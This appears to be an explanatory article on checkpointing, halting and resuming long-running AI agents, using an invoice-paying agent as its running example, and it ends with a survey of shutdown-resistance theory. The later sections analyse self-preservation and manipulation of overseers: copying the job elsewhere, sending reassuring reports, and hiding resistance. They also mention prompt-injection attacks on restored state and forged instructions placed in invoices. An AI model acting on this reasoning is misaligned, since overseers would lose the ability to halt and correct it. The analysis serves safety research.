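At that interval, saving and redoing lost work take equal time, and their combined overhead is √(2C/M). If a save takes one minute and M is eight hours, the harness should save about every 31 minutes, for an overhead of about 6.5%. The ten-hour run then takes about 10 hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. If a save takes one second, the best interval is four minutes and the overhead is 0.8%. With DeltaBox's save time of 10.83 milliseconds, the interval would be 25 seconds, which is about one step of the invoice run.

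John Young published this rule in 1974, and Daly later refined it to account for recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts. Engineers still use it when they train large models. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 graphics processors, where M was 56.2 hours and a save took 18 to 32 seconds. The engineers first saved about a third as often as the rule recommends, and lost work made up most of the overhead. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes. At that interval, which was still longer than the ideal, the overhead was 1.82%, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

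The slightly wrong interval added little overhead because the overhead changes slowly near its minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the overhead by only a quarter. A company can therefore choose a reasonable interval for its invoice agent with only a rough idea of how often it will halt the agent.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The rule assumes that halts come at random and at a constant rate, and that every save takes the same time. It also assumes that a halted run restarts from the latest checkpoint, and that repeating lost work takes as long as doing it the first time. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) adds that saving has to be quick compared with the time between halts, and treats the rule's result as only a starting point for experiments. Agents depart from these assumptions in several ways.

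Many halts are not random. People tend to stop an agent when something looks wrong, and operators may clear machines for maintenance at a set time. Many halts also come with a warning, such as a stop request or a terminate signal. If the harness can save during the grace period, almost no work is lost. M should then be the mean time between halts that come without warning, which is longer, so the harness can save less often.

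How long a save delays an agent also depends on whether the save finishes while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, as DeltaBox's saves do. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system for agents in training that estimates how long lost work would take to regenerate and how long a save would continue after the model replies. It saves when the first estimate is larger, rather than on a fixed timer.

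Redoing lost work may take less time than doing it the first time. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) tested this with a coding agent on 12 software tasks of three or four steps each. They made runs fail at a chosen step and compared recovery with and without a particular checkpoint across 53 matched pairs. When the agent would otherwise have restarted from scratch, the checkpoint preserved 156.5 seconds of work and shortened recovery by 100 seconds. When the agent already had a checkpoint from one step earlier, another one preserved 41.8 seconds of work but saved no measurable time.

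After a failure, a conventional program repeats the same calculation, but an agent works the problem out again and may take a different, possibly shorter, route. The tasks in this experiment were very small, though, with almost three quarters of the work in the first step, which Akewar and Ranjan regard as its main limitation. The invoice run is closer to what Young had in mind, because each invoice takes about as long as the last and the agent learns nothing by repeating one. Long debugging could depart from Young's rule in the other direction, with the repeat taking longer than the original work, if the agent had found a crucial clue by luck.

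The latest checkpoint may also contain the mistake that led to the halt. If the agent misreads a supplier's currency in the third hour and nobody notices until the sixth, every checkpoint saved in between includes the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that such a delay increases the time lost to each error but does not change the best interval between checkpoints. The delay is, however, a reason to keep older checkpoints. LangGraph keeps them all by default, whereas Hermes Agent keeps at most 20 per project, according to Wu and colleagues.

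A harness can instead check the work before each save. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the best interval between checks. If a check takes as long as c steps, and each step goes wrong with a small probability p, the harness should check about every √(c/p) steps. If a check takes as long as four steps and one step in 100 goes wrong, it would check every 20 steps, or every five invoices. This formula lacks the factor of 2 in Young's because the check finds an error only at the end of an interval, so the agent loses the whole interval instead of half.

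The rule's most serious gap for the invoice agent is that it counts only time. Rereading an invoice takes a few seconds, but a repeated payment costs the full amount of the invoice. With a save every 31 minutes, the agent makes about 20 payments between checkpoints, so a halt would leave an average of ten payments out of the latest checkpoint. The harness should therefore record every payment immediately before and after sending it, whatever interval it uses for the rest of the state.

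### Cheap halts and frequent halts

The calculation treats M as fixed, but when people order the halts, M depends partly on how much work a halt loses. Without checkpoints, halting the agent at invoice 217 loses 5.4 hours of work, so an employee who notices one odd payment has a good reason to wait before stopping the run. With a save every four minutes, the same halt loses two minutes of work on average, so the employee can stop the run just to check the payment.

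Faster saving should therefore lead operators to halt agents more often, though this is inferred from their incentives, not from evidence of how they behave. If halts came once an hour instead of once every eight hours, and each save took one second, the formula gives a best interval between saves of 85 seconds instead of four minutes. The overhead would rise from 0.8% to 2.4%. That would add about nine minutes to a ten-hour run, not counting the time the agent stands idle while somebody looks at the payments.

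## What goes wrong when a halted agent resumes?

An agent paying invoices might be halted in its sixth hour, after it pays invoice 217 but before it enters the payment in the ledger. If the harness resumes from a checkpoint saved just before that payment, the agent pays the invoice again and then enters the payment. The supplier has now been paid twice, but the ledger shows only one payment.

No component failed. The harness restored exactly what it had saved, and the agent took the right step given its history, but that history left out a payment that had been made.

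### Why the bank may not notice

Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A program that loses its connection during a payment must be able to retry the request without paying twice. The usual solution is to attach a unique identifier to each request. The bank keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier result and moves no money. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so programmers call the identifier an idempotency key.

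The method works only if the retry carries the same identifier as the original request. A conventional program can ensure this by saving the identifier before it sends the request, or by computing it from something fixed, such as the invoice number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may do neither. If the model itself generates the identifier after the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint removes it from the history, and the model has to generate another, which is very unlikely to match. Model output is usually partly random, and even with the randomness switched off, rounding differences in the graphics processors can change it. The bank has no record of the new identifier, so it treats the retry as a new payment. Its records then show two payments with different references, and each looks legitimate.

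Zheng and colleagues tested this by running the coding agent Claude Code, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, against simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated identifiers. They placed the checkpoint after the agent verified the action but before it carried out the action. The agent duplicated the action in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. This was a small test of one model, with the checkpoint in the worst possible place. A more capable model would also lack the old identifier, but it might check the account's recent payments before sending another.

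The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect exactly once. Users had reported repeated charges with n8n, repeated emails with CrewAI, and tools that ran twice in LangGraph. These reports don't show how common the problem is.

### Approvals that come back

Restoring a checkpoint can also return a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. The approval is a single-use token, a piece of digitally signed text. The agent deletes the data, and an employee then restores the run to the point just after the approval. The agent holds the token again, has no record of using it, and may use it on a different customer's data.

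Whether the second deletion succeeds depends on the service that receives the token. A service that checks only the signature will accept the token again, because the signature is still genuine, while one that keeps a list of used tokens will refuse it. In the tests, the first kind of service accepted the reused token both times, and the second rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows almost directly from how the services work. A bug report for Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and keys, describes a similar problem in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

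In the invoice run, the finance director's approval of one payment above €10,000 could release a second payment in the same way.

### What a resume should guarantee

A developer needs to know what a framework will repeat after a halt, and the frameworks differ. CrewAI's documentation promises that a restored run will not repeat completed work. The documentation of LlamaIndex Workflows warns that some of it will run again and tells developers to make that safe. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a common standard with six properties:

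| Property | What it requires | A violation in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded point, in the state recorded there | The agent starts again at invoice 1 |
| Exactly-once effects | No halt or resume makes an external action happen twice | The supplier of invoice 217 receives two payments |
| Fork determinism | If someone goes back on purpose and gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer | The director changes "approve" to "refuse", and the agent pays anyway |
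| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects malformed state instead of saving it | The framework saves a blank where an amount should be, and the run fails later |
| Consume-once | One approval allows the run to continue once | One approval releases two payments |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about what to repeat | Whether the agent repeats a payment depends on chance |

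Khan also requires the run to eventually finish, because otherwise a framework could avoid repeating a payment by refusing every resume. A computer-checked proof shows that a reference design can satisfy all six properties together.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the director approves a payment, the agent makes it, and the same approval arrives again. The framework should do nothing if the network has delivered a duplicate, but it should act if the director has gone back to run the step again on a separate branch. The two messages are identical, so no rule can handle both cases correctly. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the framework would be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. The message therefore needs a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new branch.

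In July 2026, Khan tested five frameworks and found that each behaved differently from the others. Most of the tests used short scripted workflows with no language model, so that a model's randomness could not affect the results.

When a LangGraph run paused for a person's answer and then continued, it repeated nothing. But when Khan killed the process after LangGraph had recorded a task as completed, the resumed run carried out the task again. A company that only ever paused its invoice agent wouldn't discover this fault until the first time somebody killed the process.

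LangGraph also ignored changed answers. If a person approved an action, then returned to the same checkpoint and refused it, LangGraph saved the refusal but acted on the approval. This happened in all 80 runs with two of Anthropic's Claude models. Khan traced it to a rule that makes LangGraph reuse the first recorded answer. The rule makes accidental duplicates harmless but also prevents a deliberate change from taking effect.

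CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. In one test, it performed an action twice, but the total in its records was correct because it had rebuilt the total from the starting values. Only a separate log of external actions showed the duplicate. If the action had been a card payment, the customer would have paid twice and CrewAI's records would have shown nothing wrong.

The other three frameworks had fewer surprises. LlamaIndex Workflows repeated work only in the cases its documentation warns about. AutoGen AgentChat passed every test Khan ran on it, but those tests covered only three of the six properties. After a crash in the middle of an operation, pydantic-graph could not read its own saved file, so it could not resume and therefore duplicated nothing.

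### One approval, sixteen payments

LangGraph handled a repeated approval correctly if the duplicate arrived after the run had finished. But when Khan had 16 processes deliver the same approval at almost the same time, LangGraph carried out the approved action 16 times, in each of ten repetitions on both of the databases tested. Across 400 runs with between two and 16 processes, it performed 2,628 actions instead of 400.

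This happens because LangGraph does not reliably record an approval as used until the approved step has finished. Any process that checks in the meantime reads the approval as unused and goes ahead, so the approval can be reused for about as long as the step takes. When the step took two seconds, four approvals spread over one second all went through. A payment request to a bank could easily take that long.

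Sixteen simultaneous approvals are a stress test, but two could come from a double click or a web service that resends a message when the reply is slow. Two processes on separate machines also produced two actions in all ten repetitions. As with CrewAI, the framework's own records showed nothing wrong. Khan does not estimate how often this happens in real use.

### When the restored state no longer fits

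Repeated actions are only one way for a resume to go wrong. Wu and colleagues identify five, and their *Safe to Resume?* measures how often each one occurs. They took 347 tasks from two benchmarks for agents and ran each task on five systems, which makes 1,735 executions. After each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and examined what the agent would continue from. The examples in this table apply their five failures to the invoice run:

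| Failure | Example | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out state that the agent needs | The conversation comes back, but the half-written list of discrepancies does not | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The history records a corrected file, but the file on the disk is the old version | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A supplier has closed the bank account that the agent checked earlier | 11.4% |
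| The agent decides differently the second time | The agent flagged an invoice as suspicious before the halt, and passes it afterwards | 67.7% |
| The restore removes the record of an external effect | The agent has paid invoice 217 and has no record of it | 2.3% |

These are shares of executions in which a resume could go wrong, whether or not it did. Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if the state involved could affect the outcome of the task, but an agent that takes a different route after a restore may well reach an equally good result. An attacker could exploit the mismatches, though. The researchers picked 30 of them and built an attack on each using malicious instructions to the agent, and all 30 attacks worked.

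The figure for external effects is low mostly because of the tasks chosen. Most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, databases or simulated environments, where a restore can undo nearly everything an agent does. The invoice run is far more likely to have effects that a restore cannot undo.

Saving more state solves only part of the problem. E2B's checkpoints of a whole virtual machine never left out internal state or combined state from different moments. But after a restore, the agents still made an important decision differently in about half the executions, and in 55 of them the outside world had changed.

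The wording of an agent's notes can add to the mismatch. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the saved state whose meaning depended on the circumstances. The most frequent was "now", with 222 uses, followed by "current state". If the invoice agent plans to pay everything due "today" and the company resumes it on Monday after a halt on Friday, the same plan covers more invoices. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the actual date, version or object instead.

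### Which checkpoint to resume from

A harness should not automatically choose the latest checkpoint, since it may contain the mistake that led to the halt. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, set up cases where an older checkpoint was the right choice. An agent had saved an approved version of a document, then a newer version that had failed a check or that the rules excluded for another reason. After a failure, one system restored the newest version and another restored the newest approved version.

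The system that restored the newest version started from an excluded document in all four scripted cases. It did the same in all 20 cases with documents written by a language model. Those runs all still finished with a document that passed the final check, because the agent repaired the fault as it worked. Checking only the finished work would therefore have missed the problem with the recovery procedure.

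A bad starting point probably doesn't matter much if the agent only edits a document, but it matters a great deal if the agent acts on the faulty state before repairing it. An invoice agent that resumes with a wrong exchange rate might correct the rate at invoice 230, after sending 13 wrong payments. Zhang and Liu built the cases so that the two systems had to choose differently, so the results show that a good final result can hide a bad choice, but not how often this happens.

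### Making sure the agent pays once

The simplest remedy is to have the harness generate the identifier instead of the model. The harness can compute it from the supplier and the invoice number before the payment, so that a restored agent's request for invoice 217 always carries the same identifier as the original request. The bank then recognises the repeat however the model words the request.

Identifiers stop a resumed agent from repeating an action only if the bank, or whatever service receives the request, checks them. An ordinary email server doesn't, so it will send the message again. The harness also has to give two requests the same identifier when they are for the same action. For an invoice payment it can use the invoice number, but if the company pays in two instalments, each needs its own identifier. An agent that writes and runs its own programs may perform actions that the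 harness cannot recognise.

Another remedy is a durable log of external effects, kept where restoring a checkpoint cannot change it. One entry per payment is not enough, because the agent can be halted between making the payment and writing the entry. If the agent pays first, the restored agent finds no entry and pays again. If it writes the entry first, the restored agent skips an invoice that nobody has paid.

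Recording an action before taking it, instead of after, merely replaces one error with the other. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because real halts would seldom fall exactly in that gap.

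The harness should record each payment both before and after sending it. If it resumes and finds the first entry without the second, it knows that the payment may not have gone through, but the log can't confirm either way. The harness can then ask the bank, or send the request again with the same identifier. If the bank supports neither, a person has to check the account.

Some companies run their programs on durable-execution engines, which record the result of each step and reuse it after a crash. Khan ran the same kind of workflow on one such engine, DBOS, and it passed every test. DBOS took between 2.9 and 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, but the difference hardly matters if the director takes ten minutes to approve. Such engines still need identifiers. Temporal, another engine, may repeat an external action after a failure, so the developer has to supply an identifier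 that the receiving service will recognise.

### Telling a retry from a new decision

A restored agent may repeat its earlier request in different words, or it may ask for something else. The harness should treat the two differently. Zheng and colleagues propose a system, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. There are three outcomes:

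- If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded answer and nothing happens outside.
- If the call differs in substance, for example in the recipient or the amount, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the call reuses a spent approval, the system informs the agent before it makes the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built the system when they published the proposal. Its weak point is the model that does the comparing, which could make mistakes or be deliberately deceived. Suppose a cleaning company sends an invoice for €500 every month. Two of its invoices in the same run would have the same recipient and amount, so a careless comparison could treat the second as a repeat and leave it unpaid. An identifier based on the invoice number would distinguish them without a model.

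Khan built and tested a fix for LangGraph that handles approvals arriving several times at once. Each process has to claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the approved step, and the database accepts only one claim. An early version made the claim when LangGraph saved the person's answer, but LangGraph does this while the approved step is already running, so the losing process had performed the action by the time its claim was refused. The working version makes the claim when LangGraph reads the saved state, before the step begins. Only one process went ahead in each of the ten repetitions on both databases.

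LangGraph uses the same function to read a paused run's state whether it is resuming the run or only displaying it. With the repair on, an employee who inspects a paused run may therefore use up the claim, unless the software marks the request as an inspection. Khan leaves the repair off by default for this reason.

### Checking again before continuing

An agent can use identifiers and logs to establish what it did before the halt, but not whether it should still continue. Overnight, the director may have withdrawn an approval, a supplier may have reported a change of bank account, or a clerk may have paid some of the invoices by hand. The harness should therefore recheck these facts when the agent resumes instead of taking them from the checkpoint.

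Zhang and Liu split resuming into two decisions: whether the saved state is still acceptable, and whether the proposed next action is. Even if a checkpoint's ledger is good, it may be wrong to retry a payment from there when the payment's outcome is unknown. If no combination of state and action is acceptable, the system should stop and refer the case to a person. Zhang and Liu count this as a correct recovery, even though the task stays unfinished.

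The researchers tested a system that enforces these decisions on 18 cases in six groups of three. In each group, one case had valid evidence and a permitted action, one had only expired evidence, and one had valid evidence but an external action with an unknown outcome. The system ran each case twice, continuing in all 12 runs where it should have and refusing in all 24 where it should not. The researchers supplied the rules and the facts, so the result shows that software can enforce a decision not to continue, but not that it could discover for itself that a supplier had closed an account.

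The software must also be unable to change the rules that govern it. In another test, Zhang and Liu replaced the program that passed on the agent's requests with one that widened the list of permitted actions. A checker that got its rules from that program accepted the run, while one with its own earlier copy rejected it, but only after the action had taken place.

Each of these checks takes time and may require a person. In the invoice run, the agent could sensibly repeat harmless work freely, such as reading invoices, and save the strict checks for payments. This is easy to arrange when the harness can identify which tools move money. It is harder with general tools such as a command line, which an agent can use to do almost anything.

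### Resuming with new instructions

People often halt an agent to change its task. Suppose the finance director halts the invoice run and adds a rule that payments above €10,000 need approval. If the harness then restores a checkpoint from before that change, the restored history won't include the rule, so the harness has to add it again before the agent takes its next step.

Even an agent that has the new instruction may fail to act on it properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with InterruptBench, which uses 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management system and a map. For each task, a language model rewrote the original instruction as a flawed first instruction and a later message that puts it right. The message can make one of three changes:

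- An addition supplies a detail that was missing.
- A revision corrects a detail that was wrong.
- A retraction removes a condition that the user does not need.

The researchers first ran each agent on the flawed instruction to count the actions it took. They then replayed that run to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They scored the agent against the corrected task and recorded how many further actions it needed.

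All six models tested date from 2025, so the scores describe an older generation. After an addition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%. The three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, completed between 23% and 30%. For every model, the success rate rose steeply over roughly the first ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that had not adapted by then seldom did so later.

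In one of the failures, a user asked for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent had entered the city centre as the starting point, the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, an art museum in the city. The agent may have noted the message, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the wrong route. Another agent succeeded by changing the form and calculating the route again. An invoice agent could fail in the same way as the first if it accepted the €10,000 rule but then sent a larger payment it had already prepared.

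It is harder to say how much of the failure rate comes from the interruption, because the benchmark has no comparison with agents that receive the full, correct instruction at the start. It compares interrupted agents with agents that never receive the correction, which do badly and score near zero when the original instruction was wrong. Some of the 45% of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after an addition may have been too hard for it even without the interruption. Depending on the model, an addition caused an otherwise successful run to fail in only one to five of the 165 tasks.

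The timing of the message had no consistent effect. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. The researchers conclude that weaker models do worse with late messages, but the published results contain identical rows for different models, so the figures for the weaker models are not reliable.

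InterruptBench's messages are also easier to handle than many real corrections, because they never invalidate work the agent has finished. The director's new rule might do so if the agent has already paid invoices above €10,000.

### Changing the problem in the middle of a thought

In InterruptBench, the message arrives between two actions. A message could also arrive while the model is still reasoning about a single step, which may take several minutes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using mathematics and programming problems and models that were not agents and used no tools. The main tests used three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The researchers recorded the model's full reasoning on each problem, then cut it off at a chosen point, inserted a message and had the model continue.

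When researchers closed the section reserved for reasoning and demanded an answer, the models generally answered better the later the cut came. But after an early cut on a hard problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they continued reasoning in the code comments.

When the researchers asked the models to hurry but let them keep reasoning, two of the three generally gave shorter responses. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones the models sometimes stopped almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

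Changing the problem did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 60% when the change came late in the reasoning. In one programming task, the original problem allowed scores from 0 upwards, but the update gave a minimum of 1. The model's reasoning identified the conflict and went back and forth over which version was correct. This kind of uncertainty accounted for roughly 80% of the errors when the update came 30% of the way through, although GPT-OSS showed little of it.

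The researchers partly remedied this by inserting a statement after the update, in the model's own voice, that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones. Programming remained difficult, especially for Qwen3. Continuing with the update usually took less reasoning than starting the problem again.

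Most companies could not copy this procedure exactly, because the providers of closed models do not let customers insert text into unfinished reasoning. A harness that uses such a model has to either wait for the current call to end or cancel it and lose the reasoning so far. The invoice agent's steps are short, so waiting causes little delay.

The remedy also carries a risk when an agent reads outside documents. A fraudulent invoice could contain text that looks like a message from the finance director, so a model has some reason to doubt a sudden change to its instructions. If the harness automatically added that it had verified the message, the forgery would be more convincing. The harness should add that sentence only after it has checked who sent the message.

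## Why would an agent resist being halted?

An agent can mishandle an interruption because it misunderstands what the user wants. It could also understand a stop request and carry on anyway, because finishing the task scores higher than stopping. Shutdown resistance is any action an agent takes to prevent, delay or get around a halt. The standard explanation of why it might happen is based on a short calculation.

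### The choice at invoice 217

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's behaviour with a number called the reward and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the invoice agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It earns R = 100 points if it pays all 400 invoices, and H points if somebody halts it first.

At invoice 217, the finance director orders a final shutdown. The agent can comply and collect H. It can also resist, for example by copying the rest of the job to another machine. Resisting works with probability s, in which case the agent finishes the run, and it costs c points in time and effort whether or not it works. On average, resisting earns sR + (1 − s)H − c, which is more than H when:

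s(R − H) > c

Let s be 60% and c be 5 points. If an unfinished run earns nothing, resisting gains 55 points on average, and it would be worth trying even with a 6% chance of success. Other reward rules change the result:

| Reward rule | Reward if halted (H) | Average gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Points only for finishing | 0 | +55 |
| A quarter of a point per invoice, halt at invoice 217 | 54.25 | +22.45 |
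| A quarter of a point per invoice, halt at invoice 392 | 98 | −3.8 |
| Points only for finishing, but a 95% chance that the company resumes the run and it finishes | 95 | −2 |
| Points only for finishing, with a 120-point penalty for resisting that the company detects half the time | 0 | −5 |

Partial credit weakens the incentive to resist because the agent keeps the points it has already earned. But the agent still gains by resisting until late in the run, when fewer than 34 invoices remain. An agent that earns points only for finishing would lose just as much if halted at invoice 399 as at invoice 217.

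A promise to resume works only if the agent believes it. With these numbers, the agent complies if it thinks the chance of resuming and finishing is above about 92%. Reliable checkpoints therefore save work and reduce the incentive to resist. The promise is less effective if the reward also depends on finishing by a deadline.

The penalty has to be large because the company won't always catch the agent. If the company catches it half the time, the penalty must exceed 110 points, which is more than the whole task is worth. If it catches the agent one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 550. A penalty also gives the agent a reason to hide its resistance. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) similarly object that penalizing deception gives an agent a reason to search for some form of deception that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

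The calculation includes no fear of death or wish to survive. If the agent earned its 100 points whenever all the invoices got paid, and a clerk was certain to pay the rest, H would be 100 and the agent would have no reason to resist even a permanent shutdown.

The calculation assumes an agent that weighs expected rewards, but a language-model agent may not work that way. It usually receives no reward once it is in use. The incentive could still shape its behaviour through training, if runs in which the agent worked around obstacles scored higher than runs in which it stopped.

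### From invoices to goals in general

The same reasoning applies to most tasks that take time. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any games after somebody unplugs it, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the observation that a machine that is off plays no chess. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", quoted in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024).

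The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. These aims include staying in operation and acquiring resources.

Short versions of this argument leave out its limits. Omohundro describes these drives as tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them, so a goal that includes obeying stop requests could override them. To resist, the agent must also know that people can halt it and be able to affect whether they do. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that meets neither condition. The invoice agent might meet both, since it can read about its own harness and run commands on a computer.

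Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random, and found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. This gives Bostrom's thesis some support, but a claim about biases across random desires is much weaker than a prediction about an agent whose developers chose its training.

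### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues turned the argument into a design problem. They imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask for a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, with five properties:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
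- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to score the agent on its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward is too low or too high.

In the invoice run, suppose there is a 50% chance that the director will order a shutdown. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by sending reassuring reports, but the effort lowers its reward for finishing from 100 points to 95. If it doesn't send them, it expects 50% of 100 points plus 50% of the shutdown reward. If it does, it expects 90% of 95 points plus 10% of the shutdown reward. Sending the reports is therefore better for the agent whenever the shutdown reward is below 88.75 points.

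The agent could also use 5 points to alarm the director and raise the chance of a shutdown to 90%. This is the better choice whenever the shutdown reward is above 101.25 points. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent might deliberately cause harm to get itself shut down. When the reward is between the two values, the agent leaves the director alone, but only because manipulation uses up points. If it didn't, the shutdown reward would have to be exactly 100 for the agent to leave the director alone.

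Thornley describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement matters because an agent that does nothing satisfies the first two.

### Thornley's theorem

Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected utility, but Thornley's First Theorem covers a wider class of agents. In the theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These options change only the probability that someone presses the button. According to the theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers what happens when someone presses the button.

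The theorem has six conditions. For each one, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could violate it and whether doing so would help. In the table, a prospect is a set of possible futures, each with a probability.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Would violating it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Possibly, but the known proposal has flaws |
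| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now | No, because it could not plan even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to interfere with the button, only about the rest of what happens | This is the most natural candidate |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | It is hard to see how |
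| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | It is hard to see how |
| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A to a lower one, with B as the alternative | No, because sensible action under uncertainty seems to require this |

In outline, the proof is that the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, so for the agent, all three options lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities. If the invoice agent prefers to continue, and interfering raises its chance of continuing from 50% to 90%, then by Better Chances it prefers to interfere.

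The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent can't easily lack one. It assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, so if it prefers neither, it must be indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must then prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

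The effort of resisting might deter the agent. But the Third Theorem shows that agents willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also make sacrifices to prevent or cause a shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Under Thornley's assumptions, it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. An agent on a ten-hour task needs patience, because much of its work produces results only later.

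Thornley counts an agent as having preferences if it acts as though it has them, whether or not it has feelings. The theorems don't predict which outcome a particular agent will prefer, so they don't predict whether it will resist shutdown or seek it.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which outcome most goals favour. They use Markov decision processes, which model an environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible reward.

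Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and apply it to the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a living player still has thousands of possible futures. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

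The result counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only optimal policies, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the argument beyond optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions. Applying it to trained agents is still a large step. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained agents optimise, which is a reason for caution about Turner's own theorems.

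Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this. An invoice agent that avoids one halt is still far from taking power from people.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theory to training. An agent encounters only some situations in training, and several goals may fit everything it did in them. For example, researchers trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

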